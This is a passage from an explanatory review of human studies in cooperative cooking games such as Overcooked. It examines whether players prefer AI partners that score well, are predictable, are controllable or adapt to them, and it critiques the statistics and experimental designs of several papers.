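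Players also used five-point scales to rate whether each partner adapted to them, seemed human-like and was frustrating. The paper plots these answers but reports no tests of the differences between agents. It also has no question about which partner players preferred or would choose again. The frustration rating comes closest, but a player might be frustrated by a fast partner that keeps taking the last onion and still choose it again because they make more soups together.

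Asking players which partner they preferred would have been especially useful in Counter Circuit. GOAT, GAMMA and MEP scored similarly there, so any clear difference in preference would have suggested that players noticed something the average score doesn't measure, as they may have with BCP and PP. But with only 40 players, the study might have been too small to detect a difference the size of the one Strouse and colleagues found.

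### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When the best-scoring agent is also the most popular one, it's tempting to conclude that people like partners because they score well. But that conclusion can refer to three different claims:

- Agents with higher average scores are also more popular on average.
- An individual player prefers the partner from their own better round.
- A higher score causes a player to like a partner more.

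The FCP study tests the claim about averages and mostly supports it. FCP scored highest and was the partner players liked most. BCP and PP were an exception, because their scores were nearly tied but players preferred one over the other. Five agents are very few for judging how closely score and preference agree in general, especially when three of them are FCP, a reduced FCP and the self-play agents that FCP was designed to improve on. A different set of agents could show a much weaker relationship between score and preference.

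The claim about individual players doesn't follow from the averages. The following four players are invented.

| Player | Soups with A | Soups with B | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Average or total | 3 | 2.75 | A, by 3 to 1 |

Partner A can have the higher average score and be chosen more often even if every player prefers the partner they scored lower with. Real players are unlikely to all do this, especially when they earn 10 cents per soup, but we can't work out from the averages alone how many do.

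For each choice, Strouse and colleagues knew who the two partners were and how many soups the player made with each. But the model they report for preferences uses only the identity of the other agent and an adjustment for the individual player. Adding the difference in soups between the two rounds would show whether players tended to choose the partner they scored higher with, and whether they still preferred BCP to PP when they made the same number of soups with both. The GOAT study can't be used to answer this question, because players weren't asked to choose between partners.

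Even if players reliably chose the partner from their higher-scoring round, the score might not be the cause. An agent that stays out of the player's way makes the round less annoying and leaves more time to make soup. A player who didn't care about the score could prefer that agent, and preference would still be strongly correlated with score. Causation could also run the other way if people try harder with a partner they like.

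To test whether the score itself matters, researchers would need to change the score without changing the partner. They could make soup cook faster in randomly chosen rounds. If players liked the same agent better in those rounds, the extra soups would be a likely reason, although faster cooking also means less waiting. A cleaner experiment might keep the kitchen the same and pay randomly chosen players a larger bonus per soup, to measure how much the money affects their preference for the higher-scoring partner. Neither study varied the score or the bonus in this way, so neither shows whether people would like the same partner more if it earned them more soups.

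## Do players prefer partners they can predict or control?

A partner that always takes the same route around the kitchen is easy to plan around, even if it isn't very flexible. In the study by Li and colleagues, players rated an agent like this slightly higher than the team's own agent, COLE, in one kitchen, but preferred COLE overall. In later experiments, seeing a partner's settings made it seem more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable, while choosing the settings made it seem more predictable and more enjoyable.

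### The partner that always went counterclockwise

Li and colleagues recruited 148 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and discarded 18 questionnaires that were incomplete or had zero for every answer. Of the remaining 130 players, 70 had never played *Overcooked* and seven considered themselves experts. Each played ten one-minute rounds, two in each of the five kitchens. One partner was always COLE, and the other was FCP, MEP, a self-play agent or an agent from population-based training (PBT), a method similar to population play. Players could tell their two partners apart only by hat color. Each player earned 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for each kitchen in which they reached a target score.

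After each round, players rated three statements from 1 to 7. These covered how well the player and the agent worked together, whether the agent helped the team succeed and whether the player understood what the agent was trying to do. After all ten rounds, players compared their two partners on fluency, preference and understanding.

COLE had the highest ratings on all three statements, and the highest score, in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, players rated all the agents except self-play about equally. Players rated MEP slightly higher than COLE only in Coordination Ring, where MEP also scored slightly more points.

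Li and colleagues concluded from the recorded rounds that MEP did well there because it always went counterclockwise, so people quickly learned to work around it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which could lead to more conflicts. They write that people adapted to MEP by choosing "the opposite direction", which is puzzling because two cooks going round a narrow ring in opposite directions will meet head-on.

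The paper calls the favorable ratings of MEP misconceptions, partly because MEP does worse with other kinds of partner. But players were rating a single round in a single kitchen, so if they said they understood an agent that always went counterclockwise, they were probably right.

MEP's higher score could also explain its higher ratings. If the fixed route raised the score by reducing collisions, players could have liked the higher score without caring about the route.

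Players preferred COLE to every other agent in the final comparisons. In the table, 0.5 means no preference, and values closer to 1 mean a stronger preference for COLE.

| COLE compared with | Fluency | Preference | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PBT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The paper describes these numbers as average scores, so values above 0.8 don't show, as it claims, that players gave COLE a better than 80% chance of outperforming self-play. If the numbers are seven-point ratings rescaled to 0–1, the preference of 0.68 over MEP was 5.1 on the original scale, about one point from neutral. Only about 32 players compared COLE with each of the other agents, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

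The comparisons don't conflict with the ratings in Coordination Ring, because players made them only once, after playing in all five kitchens. If MEP were half a point ahead in Coordination Ring, level in Cramped Room and one point behind in the other three, COLE would still be half a point ahead on average. Players may also have remembered the last kitchens best, which would have helped COLE. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, ending with Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where COLE had the better ratings.

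COLE's lead over each of the four agents was 0.07 or 0.08 larger on preference than on understanding. This is only weak evidence that players liked COLE for more than being easy to understand, because the differences are small and the question about understanding was oddly worded ("Which agent did you understand with?").

### When one partner wins on everything

A larger questionnaire doesn't necessarily isolate predictability. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports a study of 66 people playing a similar burrito-making game, in which each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The paper's agent, PIP, estimates where an unseen partner is and what they will do next. Each person played one two-minute round with PIP, one with GAMMA and one with GOAT, in random order.

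Players rated PIP's predictability at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 3.33 for GAMMA and 3.11 for GOAT. But PIP also scored about 30% more points than either of them and had the highest ratings in the five other categories, including adaptability and coordination. Of the 66 players, 48 ranked it first. Players may have preferred PIP because they could predict it, or they may have called it predictable because the round went well.

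The three agents ranked in the same order in all six categories, with PIP first, GAMMA second and GOAT last. This could be a halo effect, though not one based only on score, since GOAT scored slightly more than GAMMA on average. Or PIP may actually be better in all six ways. PIP's designers built it to predict people, which is different from making it easy for people to predict.

To test whether predictability itself matters, researchers need to change it while keeping everything else about the partner the same. One experiment came close by changing only what players could see.

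### How Behavior Shaping works

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, introduced Behavior Shaping, a training method that produces an agent with adjustable habits. The agent still gets the ordinary reward for soup, but it also gets a personal reward or penalty for doing certain jobs itself. Its reward at each step is

*r′* = *R* + *ω*₁ × *D* + *ω*₂ × *O* + *ω*₃ × *P*

where *R* is the shared reward of 1 for each dish the pair delivers. *D*, *O* and *P* count the dishes the agent delivers, the onions it puts in a pot and the soups it puts on a plate during that step. The three weights, *ω*₁, *ω*₂ and *ω*₃, set how much the agent gains or loses by doing these jobs.

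For example, the weight on delivering changes what the agent gets for one dish:

| Weight on delivering | Reward if the agent delivers | Reward if its partner delivers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

At −1, the agent does better by leaving the dish for its partner, and at 1 it does better by delivering the dish itself. The weight on onions can have a larger effect because a soup needs three. At −1, the agent loses 3 points by filling a pot and gains only 1 from the finished soup.

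The program draws new weights at random before each training game and includes them in what the agent observes. Most draws fall between −1 and 1, but some are larger. The agent learns to behave differently for different weights, so a person can later change its behavior by changing the weights, without retraining it.

The agent trains with a copy of itself that has its own random weights. In one game the partner may avoid onions, and in the next it may try to deliver everything. A single program therefore gives the agent some of the varied practice that FCP gets from a pool of 96 partners.

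The weights control how the pair divides the work, but not how the agent moves. A player can use them to ask the agent to leave the onions alone, but not to go clockwise or get out of the way.

### Behavior Shaping without the controls

McDonald and Gonzalez first tested whether Behavior Shaping produces a good partner when players don't know about the weights. They recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. With all the weights set to zero, each person compared the Behavior Shaping agent with a self-play agent twice in each of the five kitchens. For each comparison, they played a 45-second round with each agent and chose the one they preferred.

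People delivered significantly more dishes with the Behavior Shaping agent in four of the five kitchens, and most players preferred it in those four. It had no advantage on either measure in the fifth, Forced Coordination.

McDonald and Gonzalez attribute this to the choice of weights. In Forced Coordination, only the right-hand cook can fill pots, plate soup or deliver it. Changing the left-hand cook's weights therefore has no direct effect on its behavior, so the right-hand cook trains with less varied partners. McDonald and Gonzalez also argue that the left-hand cook learns less because its partner is sometimes trained to avoid cooking. But people always played on the left in the experiment, so the weaker left-hand agent could affect them only by having been a poor training partner for the right-hand agent they played with.

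This experiment provides more evidence that preference tends to follow score. It can't show whether people want control, because the players had none.

### What happened when players got the controls

For their second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 116 people and paid them a bonus for each dish. The players met the same agent in three versions:

- **Controllable:** The player chose Encourage, Neutral or Discourage for "Delivering Dishes" and for "Onions in Pot". These stood for weights of 1, 0 and −1, and the delivery control also set the weight on plating.
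- **Fixed:** The program chose the settings at random, and the player could see them but not change them.
- **Hidden:** The program chose the settings at random and didn't show them to the player.

In the fixed and hidden versions, the settings stayed the same from round to round, and the program never discouraged both jobs. Each person played in two kitchens. In each one, they had three rounds with each version and a tenth round with whichever version they chose.

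After every round, players rated whether the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with, on sliders from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". McDonald and Gonzalez divided each slider into 21 equal buckets. They then compared the versions using a regression that controlled for the score, the kitchen, the settings and each player's tendency to give high or low ratings.

The numbers in the table are changes in a rating, measured in buckets, with standard errors in brackets.

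| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, compared with hidden | 1.76 (0.25) | 0.39 (0.24) | 0.18 (0.23) |
| Controllable, compared with hidden | 2.09 (0.27) | 1.55 (0.25) | 1.39 (0.25) |
| One more dish | 0.90 (0.05) | 1.25 (0.05) | 1.23 (0.04) |

Displaying the settings made the partner seem more predictable, even though the program chose the fixed and hidden settings in much the same way. But players didn't rate the partner significantly more effective or enjoyable when the settings were displayed. The margins of error allow for an improvement of at most about 0.9 buckets in effectiveness and 0.6 in enjoyment. Giving players control significantly raised their ratings of the partner's predictability, effectiveness and enjoyability.

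This is the best evidence here that predictability alone doesn't do much for enjoyment, but it covers only one kind of predictability. A player who sees "Encourage" next to "Onions in Pot" knows which job the partner favors, but not which way it will walk or when it will block the corridor. A fixed route lets the player predict those movements, so this result doesn't rule out that players in the COLE study liked MEP's constant route.

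An extra dish also came with a predictability rating 0.90 buckets higher. A partner that is easier to predict could help the pair make more soup, but a halo effect would produce the same result.

### How many dishes is control worth?

The regression lets us express the value of control in dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez define the score as the number of dishes delivered, and they don't mention rescaling it for the regression. Each extra dish therefore goes with an increase of 1.25 buckets in effectiveness and 1.23 in enjoyment. Dividing the effect of control by the effect of a dish gives

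effectiveness: 1.55 ÷ 1.25 = 1.24 dishes

enjoyment: 1.39 ÷ 1.23 = 1.13 dishes

Controlling the partner improved ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment about as much as delivering one more dish. If we assume the errors in the two coefficients are unrelated, the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 1.6 dishes for effectiveness and 0.7 to 1.5 for enjoyment. On a seven-point scale, enjoyment would improve by about 0.4 points.

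The comparison above is with the hidden version, so it includes any benefit of seeing the settings. Compared with the fixed version, control was worth 0.93 dishes in effectiveness ((1.55 − 0.39) ÷ 1.25) and 0.98 dishes in enjoyment ((1.39 − 0.18) ÷ 1.23).

The calculation compares the effects of control and dishes on ratings, but nobody had to choose between the two, so it doesn't show that players would give up a dish to have control. With a bonus for every dish, players might enjoy having control but still pick the higher-scoring partner.

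The effect of control may also include the benefit of settings that suit the player. One person might hate fetching onions and another might hate delivering, and each can choose a partner that does the job they dislike, while a random setting often won't match their preference. The regression adjusts for the average effect of each setting, but not for how well it suits a particular person. Researchers could separate the effect of choosing from the effect of better-suited settings by secretly giving some players a fixed partner with the settings they had chosen earlier. If players still preferred the controllable partner, the act of choosing would matter in itself.

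### When the partner ignores its settings

After rounds with visible settings, players also rated the statement "my partner followed its behavior settings." McDonald and Gonzalez added this rating to a second regression, which compared only the controllable and fixed versions.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, compared with fixed | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| One more dish | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
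| One more bucket on "followed its settings" | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Additional effect of that bucket when controllable | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In this comparison, players didn't find the controllable partner significantly more or less predictable, but they did find it more effective and enjoyable. These advantages depended on how well players thought it had followed its settings. When that rating is average, the advantages are those in the first row, 0.94 buckets for effectiveness and 0.83 for enjoyment. They shrink by 0.18 and 0.16 buckets respectively for each bucket the rating falls below average, so both disappear at about five buckets below.

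It seems natural that people would be more annoyed by a partner that ignores their own instructions than by one that ignores a computer's. But the rating of whether the partner followed instructions is also an opinion, collected at the same time as the others, and players who enjoyed the round might have rated the partner more generously. Adding this rating to the regression roughly halves the effect of a dish on effectiveness and enjoyment, so the rating clearly overlaps with how well the round went.

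McDonald and Gonzalez could check this by using the game record to count, for each setting, how many onions the agent put in pots and how many dishes it plated and delivered. If players still gave lower ratings when the agent measurably departed from its instructions, we could be more confident that the departures were the reason.

### Which partner players chose

For the tenth round in each kitchen, players had to choose which version of the partner to play with. McDonald and Gonzalez estimated the probability of each choice, adjusting for the kitchen, the fixed settings and the player's scores with each version. In all five kitchens, they predicted that players would choose the controllable partner most of the time.

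But someone who cared only about money could have made the same choice, because the fixed partner kept one random setting while the controllable partner offered nine combinations, one of which might earn more. Adjusting for past scores doesn't remove that incentive, since players might expect to do better with a setting they hadn't tried.

Researchers could remove it by offering players a choice between setting the controls themselves and having the computer use the highest-scoring combination. Anyone who still chose to set the controls would be giving up expected pay to do so.

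### Did players give up dishes for predictability?

McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at the settings players chose for the final round. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that an agent with one job is easier to predict than one that might do either, and they take the choices as some indication that players valued predictability over the score.

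Players may not have known which settings scored best. Before the final round, each player had set the controls for only three rounds in that kitchen, so they could have tried at most three of the nine combinations. The fixed partner might have shown them a fourth. Players also couldn't average scores across many people, as McDonald and Gonzalez could.

Even a combination that a player had tried was hard to judge from one round. Suppose, as an invented example, that one setting earns half a dish more than another on average, and that scores with either typically vary by 1.5 dishes from round to round. A player who tries each once and picks the higher-scoring one will choose the better setting only about 59% of the time. The problem would be worse in practice because players were also improving as they played.

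The choices in Counter Circuit fit this explanation better. Players were split between two combinations, neither of which had the best average score. One encouraged onions and discouraged delivery, and players who chose it may have wanted predictability. The other encouraged both jobs, which makes the agent less predictable by McDonald and Gonzalez's reasoning. Players who chose that one gave up dishes without gaining predictability, so they had probably misjudged what would work.

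In Forced Coordination, the vast majority of players encouraged both jobs. This makes sense because only the agent could do them, and players could tell that by looking at the kitchen.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the players' choices, since players who were only guessing would have spread their choices more evenly. They evidently had some reason to give the agent one job. They may have wanted a predictable partner, but they may also have thought that dividing the work would produce more soup. That's a sensible guess in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is closer to one part of the work. And if another combination was only equally good, players lost nothing by choosing the specialised partner.

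The ratings also make the predictability explanation less convincing. Displaying the settings made the partner seem more predictable but didn't clearly make it more enjoyable. It would be surprising if players gave up paid dishes for a kind of predictability they didn't much enjoy.

Before the final round, researchers could show players the average number of dishes for each combination in their kitchen. If many still chose a specialised partner that earned less, ignorance of the scores would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers could then ask players whether they wanted a predictable partner or just disliked doing the other job.

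### Editing the partner's rules

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave players a different kind of control in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They trained an agent that chooses actions, such as fetching an onion, by following a small decision tree of yes-or-no questions. Players could read the whole tree and change it between rounds.

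Their case for control began with the Carroll agents in Coordination Ring. When a human player tried passing ingredients over the counter, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the round and the pair scored nothing. When the player copied the agent's clockwise route, the pair scored 40 points. The agent's way of working was predictable, but the player had no way to ask for a different one.

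Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups. One group could edit the tree, another could only view it, and a third played with the same agent without seeing the tree. The fourth group played with an agent that retrained itself between rounds, and the fifth with FCP. Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, a larger kitchen where soups with mixed ingredients earned more points.

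In Optional Collaboration, players who could edit the tree rated the collaboration significantly more fluent than players who couldn't see it. Paleja and colleagues report no significant difference in fluency ratings between players who could edit the tree and those who could only view it, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from control. The editing group also scored higher than the viewing group, and better results may have contributed to its favorable ratings.

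In Forced Coordination, FCP scored significantly higher than all the other agents, but the ratings didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. In Optional Collaboration, FCP had no significant advantage over the editable partner in either score or ratings.

These null results are weak evidence because each group had only ten people. A standard comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a questionnaire. Each person also played with only one kind of partner, which makes the ratings noisier.

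Some players had trouble with the editor. Its average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and the paper describes scores above 75 as good and below 35 as poor. In Optional Collaboration, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public would probably find the editor harder. Choosing between Encourage, Neutral and Discourage is much simpler but gives players far less say over what their partner does.

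## Do players notice when a partner adapts to them, and do they value it?

Players tend to rate adaptive agents as more adaptive, but it isn't clear that they are noticing the adaptation, because in each of the four studies below the adaptive agent also earned the highest score. In one of these studies, a few players described adaptation in an agent that had no memory of their actions.

### Three explanations for a good fit

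Suppose a player in Coordination Ring carries onions clockwise and, after a clumsy start, hardly ever meets the agent head-on. This could have happened in three ways:

- **The agent adapted.** It picked up the player's direction and followed it. With a player who went anticlockwise, it would have gone anticlockwise too.
- **The agent is tolerant.** It waits in a corner until the way is clear, and would do the same with anyone.
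- **The player adapted.** The agent always goes clockwise, and the player fell in with it after a few collisions.

Biswas and colleagues point out that training an agent with many different partners doesn't guarantee that it will adapt to them, because it may learn one way of playing that works acceptably with everybody. They call this tolerant behavior "conformant".

Researchers can tell an adaptive agent from a tolerant one by putting the agent in the same position with two different partners. A tolerant agent will act the same way both times, while an adaptive one may act differently because of what each partner did earlier. A player can't make this comparison, so someone who agrees that "the agent adapted to me" is partly guessing how it would have acted with somebody else.

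### Adapting within a round

CECP, the agent from Zhang and colleagues, has to infer how its partner plays during a single round. Like FCP, it trained with self-play agents saved at different stages of training, but CECP and its six partners trained in many computer-generated kitchens. CECP also had to predict the state of the game one step later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

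In the human study, 73 people each played one 200-step round with each of six agents, in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen. The study compared CECP with FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE (which learns to identify its partner from recent play) and CEC (a self-play agent trained in many kitchens). Of the six, only CECP and CEC had never trained in the two test kitchens. For each round, the program picked one of eight trained copies of the agent.

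CECP scored significantly more than all five other agents. Players also rated it higher for adapting to them and lower for being frustrating and getting in the way. They rated how consistent and human-like each agent was, but Zhang and colleagues only plot those ratings and claim no advantage for CECP on either. The researchers did not ask players which partner they would choose again.

A halo effect could explain the adaptation rating, since an agent that stays out of the way may seem considerate even if it treats every player the same. Players received a flat $11, so they had no financial reason to favor the partner that made more soup.

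Rounds with simulated partners provide better evidence of adaptation. Zhang and colleagues compared CECP's actions in the same position when it was paired with partners from different stages of training, and found reliable differences in all five standard kitchens. In one position in Coordination Ring, CECP is holding an onion, the top pot contains two onions and the right-hand pot contains one. CECP tends to use the closer right-hand pot with a well-trained partner, but with a poorly trained one it more often fills the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

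Zhang and colleagues also used CECP's internal activity to estimate the skill of the study's participants. On average, the people classed as most skilled reported the most experience with *Overcooked*, though the estimates matched reported experience only loosely. CECP's internal activity therefore seems to contain some information about the person it is playing with. But the researchers used only simulated partners to test whether that information affects how CECP plays.

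The TALENTS agent, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, explicitly estimates its partner's strategy. Its designers identified a set of typical strategies from recorded games between agents, then trained TALENTS to respond to each one. During a round, TALENTS uses each strategy to predict the partner's next action and adjusts that strategy's weight based on how accurate the prediction was. It then plays its response to the strategy with the most weight.

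The update has two steps:

interim weight ∝ old weight × *p*^0.2

new weight = 0.6 × interim weight + 0.4 ÷ *K*

Here *p* is the probability the strategy assigned to what the partner did, and *K* is the number of strategies. The interim weights are scaled to add up to 1. The second step moves all the weights closer together, so that no strategy's weight becomes too small to recover.

In an invented example, two strategies, A and B, start with equal weight. The partner takes an action that has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. A's weight rises from 50% to 53.5% in the first step and falls to 52.1% in the second. If the partner keeps acting this way, A's weight levels off at about 55%. If the partner then switches to actions with a probability of 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B, B takes the lead after two actions. Without the second step, it would take 101 actions favoring B to outweigh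 100 favoring A.

The designers tested this by replacing a simulated partner halfway through a round with one that had different habits. TALENTS revised its estimate, but a version without the second step didn't and earned less in the second half.

In a human study of TALENTS, people played one four-minute round with it, one with GAMMA and one with a plain population-trained agent. This version of the game had two recipes and timed orders. TALENTS scored significantly more than both other agents. Players rated it significantly higher than the plain agent on fluency and trust, but the study reports no significant advantage over GAMMA on either scale. It also reports no significant differences in workload, coordination or satisfaction.

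Even the evidence for advantages over the plain agent is weak. The overall differences in fluency and trust had *p* values of 0.02 and 0.04, and neither is significant after adjusting for the testing of five scales.

The comparison with GAMMA is more useful here. GAMMA also trained with partners from a generative model, but it doesn't estimate which strategy its partner is using, so it is closer to a tolerant agent. TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA, but there's no clear sign that players felt the difference. They may have felt it without the study detecting it, since only a little over half of the participants gave ratings.

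The TALENTS study didn't ask players whether their partner adapted, so it has no adaptation rating that a halo effect could distort. The closest item is about whether the team's fluency improved over time, and a player could agree with that because they got better with practice.

### Adapting from one round to the next

Players have little chance to see a partner change in a single round, so Wang and colleagues had them play more than one with the same partner. Their agent, CooT, chooses each action using a record of its last five rounds with that partner. The record starts empty, and CooT adds each round when it ends. They trained CooT on games between an agent with a particular habit, such as avoiding dishes, and an agent that had learned to play as well as possible with it. CooT learned to recognize the habit from the record and copy the suitable response.

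Thirty-six people each played eight 40-second rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They could tell the agents apart only by color. After each set of eight rounds, they rated the agent and wrote a comment, and they also picked the best agent overall. Wang and colleagues sorted the 144 comments with a language model and checked the results by hand.

| | CooT | MEP | BC | HSP |
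|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 63.5 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 40.5 |
| Collaboration rating | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Adaptivity rating | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Players who chose it as best | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Comments describing adaptation | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Negative comments | 13 | 11 | 19 | 21 |

Half the players (18 of 36) chose CooT. If people had picked at random, at least that many would have chosen it only about one time in a thousand, so the preference is probably real. It's much less clear that they chose it because it adapts. Its adaptivity rating was only 0.2 higher than that of MEP, which Wang and colleagues use as a comparison that doesn't adapt between rounds, and they report no test of the difference.

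Score doesn't fully explain the adaptivity ratings either. MEP and BC scored about the same, but players rated MEP 1.1 points higher for adaptivity. BC outscored HSP by more than ten points but got a lower adaptivity rating. However, the four agents rank in the same order on adaptivity as on collaboration, so players may have rated an agent as adaptive just because they liked working with it.

Wang and colleagues analyzed players' comments because they were concerned about a halo effect. CooT had the most comments describing adaptation, but they came from only nine of the 36 players. They published which players made these comments, so we can compare the agents player by player. In a standard paired test, CooT's lead isn't significant over BC (*p* = 0.11), MEP (*p* = 0.23) or HSP (*p* = 0.34).

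MEP had slightly fewer negative comments than CooT, even though the language model had instructions to ignore negative comments that mentioned improvement. This rule would tend to favor a partner that seemed to get better.

The three comments about BC are the most revealing, because BC can't adapt in the way these players described. It chooses each action from the current position alone, with no memory of anything earlier in that round or in previous rounds. The players may have got better at working with BC and mistaken this for a change in the agent, or BC may have happened to react well to where they were standing. Some of the comments counted for CooT are ambiguous too. One player wrote that "we become more efficient", which could easily describe the player's own learning.

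BC is also a useful comparison because it learned from the same games as CooT. The main difference is that CooT has access to the record, although it also has a more powerful network. Players strongly favored CooT over BC, so they may well value an AI that remembers its partner. But CooT also scored 12.5 points more, and we can't tell how much of the preference came from the higher score.

CooT clearly changed its play with simulated partners. Its scores rose over about the first 15 rounds, and after a sudden change of partner it recovered in an average of 3.7 rounds. For human partners, the paper reports only average scores. Scores for each of the eight rounds would show whether teams improved faster with CooT than with agents that have no record of earlier rounds, and would be much better evidence of adaptation than a rating.

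### Who adapted to whom?

Biswas and colleagues did measure improvement with people. They trained their agent, NestRL, for games in which both partners adapt at once. They started with scripted partners that stuck to one recipe each. They then trained agents to work with these partners, and the agents learned to wait and see what the other cook was making. Finally, they trained NestRL with those agents.

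The two cooks had 40 seconds to make one of three salads. Each salad needed one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so they had to settle on the same salad without talking. The 25 participants played two sets of five rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, and earned a bonus for each set in which they delivered all five salads.

Teams delivered in 79.6% of rounds with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (*p* = 0.024). Success rose over the five rounds of a set with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (*p* = 0.008). General practice at the game can't easily explain this, since Biswas and colleagues balanced the order of the agents.

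Players then rated each agent and their workload on seven-point scales.

| | PACE | NestRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team was successful | 3.60 | 5.48 | +1.88 |
| Agent adapted to me | 2.56 | 4.42 | +1.86 |
| Agent was proactive | 2.92 | 4.24 | +1.32 |
| Mental demand | 6.06 | 4.90 | −1.16 |
| Effort | 6.78 | 5.60 | −1.18 |
| Feeling rushed | 6.64 | 4.92 | −1.72 |
| Frustration | 6.24 | 4.32 | −1.92 |

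All these differences are significant except for proactivity (*p* = 0.071). But the adaptation rating rose by almost exactly as much as the rating of the team's success, and frustration fell by about the same amount. We would expect this if players were mostly reporting that the rounds had gone better. Even with NestRL, the adaptation rating was only a little above the middle of the scale.

The rising success rate shows that somebody adapted, though not necessarily NestRL. Biswas and colleagues also tested it with simulated partners that could make any of the salads, and NestRL committed to a recipe first in about 80% of those rounds. When it did, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time, so NestRL mostly led and its partner followed. If people behaved similarly, success may have risen because they learned to watch which ingredient NestRL picked up. They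 would then have been crediting the agent with their own adaptation.

NestRL can also follow its partner's lead. In another test, each simulated partner could make only some of the salads, and NestRL didn't know which ones. It picked up an ingredient and held it while the partner reacted. If the partner couldn't use that ingredient, NestRL switched to a suitable one in 61% of rounds. The switch often came too late, and teams delivered a salad in only 21% of those rounds, but they never delivered one when NestRL failed to switch.

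Biswas and colleagues could find out who adapted in the human study by counting how often each cook gave way in rounds where the two started on different salads. They did a similar analysis for simulated partners but don't report one for people.

Players also varied widely around these averages. The *t* values imply enough variation that some players must have delivered more salads with PACE, and some must have rated PACE as more adaptive. If these were the same players, a halo effect would be more likely. If players who delivered more salads with PACE still rated NestRL as more adaptive, the score would be unlikely to explain their ratings.

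A better way to test whether players value adaptation would be to show CooT the player's own earlier rounds in half of the sets and somebody else's in the other half. CooT would have the same training in both and would still change from round to round, but with somebody else's record the changes would suit a different person. If players preferred the version with their own record, even after similar scores, we could be fairly confident that they value a partner that adapts to them.

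### Does adapting make a partner harder to predict?

A partner that adapts could be harder to play with, because a player who has just learned its route has to start again when the route changes. That may be why the agent that always went counterclockwise did well compared with the more flexible COLE in Coordination Ring.

Two partners who both adapt can also get in each other's way. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in the ring. If neither turns round, they stay stuck, and if both turn round, they meet again on the other side. They solve the problem only if exactly one of them changes direction. If each turns round with probability *p*, independently of the other, the chance of this is

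2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. If the agent never turns round, the player can solve the problem every time by turning round. A stubborn agent is therefore sometimes easier to work with than one that tries to be helpful at the same moment as the player. Biswas and colleagues make a similar point about recipes, warning that a pair may keep switching without ever settling on one. NestRL avoids this by committing early, which also gives the player something definite to respond to.

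The ratings don't show that adaptive agents seemed less predictable, but they hardly test it. Zhang and colleagues asked about consistency but draw no conclusion from the answers. Players in the TALENTS study rated whether their partner was "reliable and predictable", but that rating was averaged with four other items about trust. The average was higher for TALENTS than for the plain agent, so any loss of predictability was too small to outweigh the other items. Players reported less mental demand with NestRL than with PACE, which suggests they weren't struggling to keep up with NestRL's changes, although a team that succeeds more often may also find the task less demanding.

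The comments about CooT suggest that players differ. One called it "more predictable". Another thought it played best at the beginning and became confusing after several rounds. A third called it stubborn about its route but thought it had found the player's "behavior pattern" and was trying to change. All three had the same agent, but its behavior depends on its record, so by the eighth round each may have played with a somewhat different partner.

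## Does a high team score mean the agent helped?

A high team score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent helped, because the pair gets the same points no matter who does the work. A beginner who makes one soup alone and three with an agent has gained two soups, while a skilled player who makes four either way has gained none, even though the skilled player's team scores higher.

Researchers can estimate what an agent adds by having each player also do a round alone, but comparing the scores won't show how the two worked together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026; separate from the NestRL study) proposes counting how often one player's work feeds into the other's. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, this count had little relation to the score, and agents ignored most of what people left for them.

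### Required and optional cooperation

Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) distinguished required from optional cooperation in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*. A task requires cooperation if the group can complete it but no single member can. Checking this is very hard in general, but in a small kitchen you can usually tell from the floor plan.

Required cooperation can arise because team members can do different things. In one of Zhang and Kambhampati's examples, each truck can drive only within its own city, so delivering packages in several cities takes several trucks. Forced Coordination is similar because neither cook can cross the dividing counter.

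In Counter Circuit, either cook can reach everything. Zhang and Kambhampati write that when one agent is enough, using more is "an efficiency matter". A partner there can save time but isn't needed to make the soup.

### How to count cooperation

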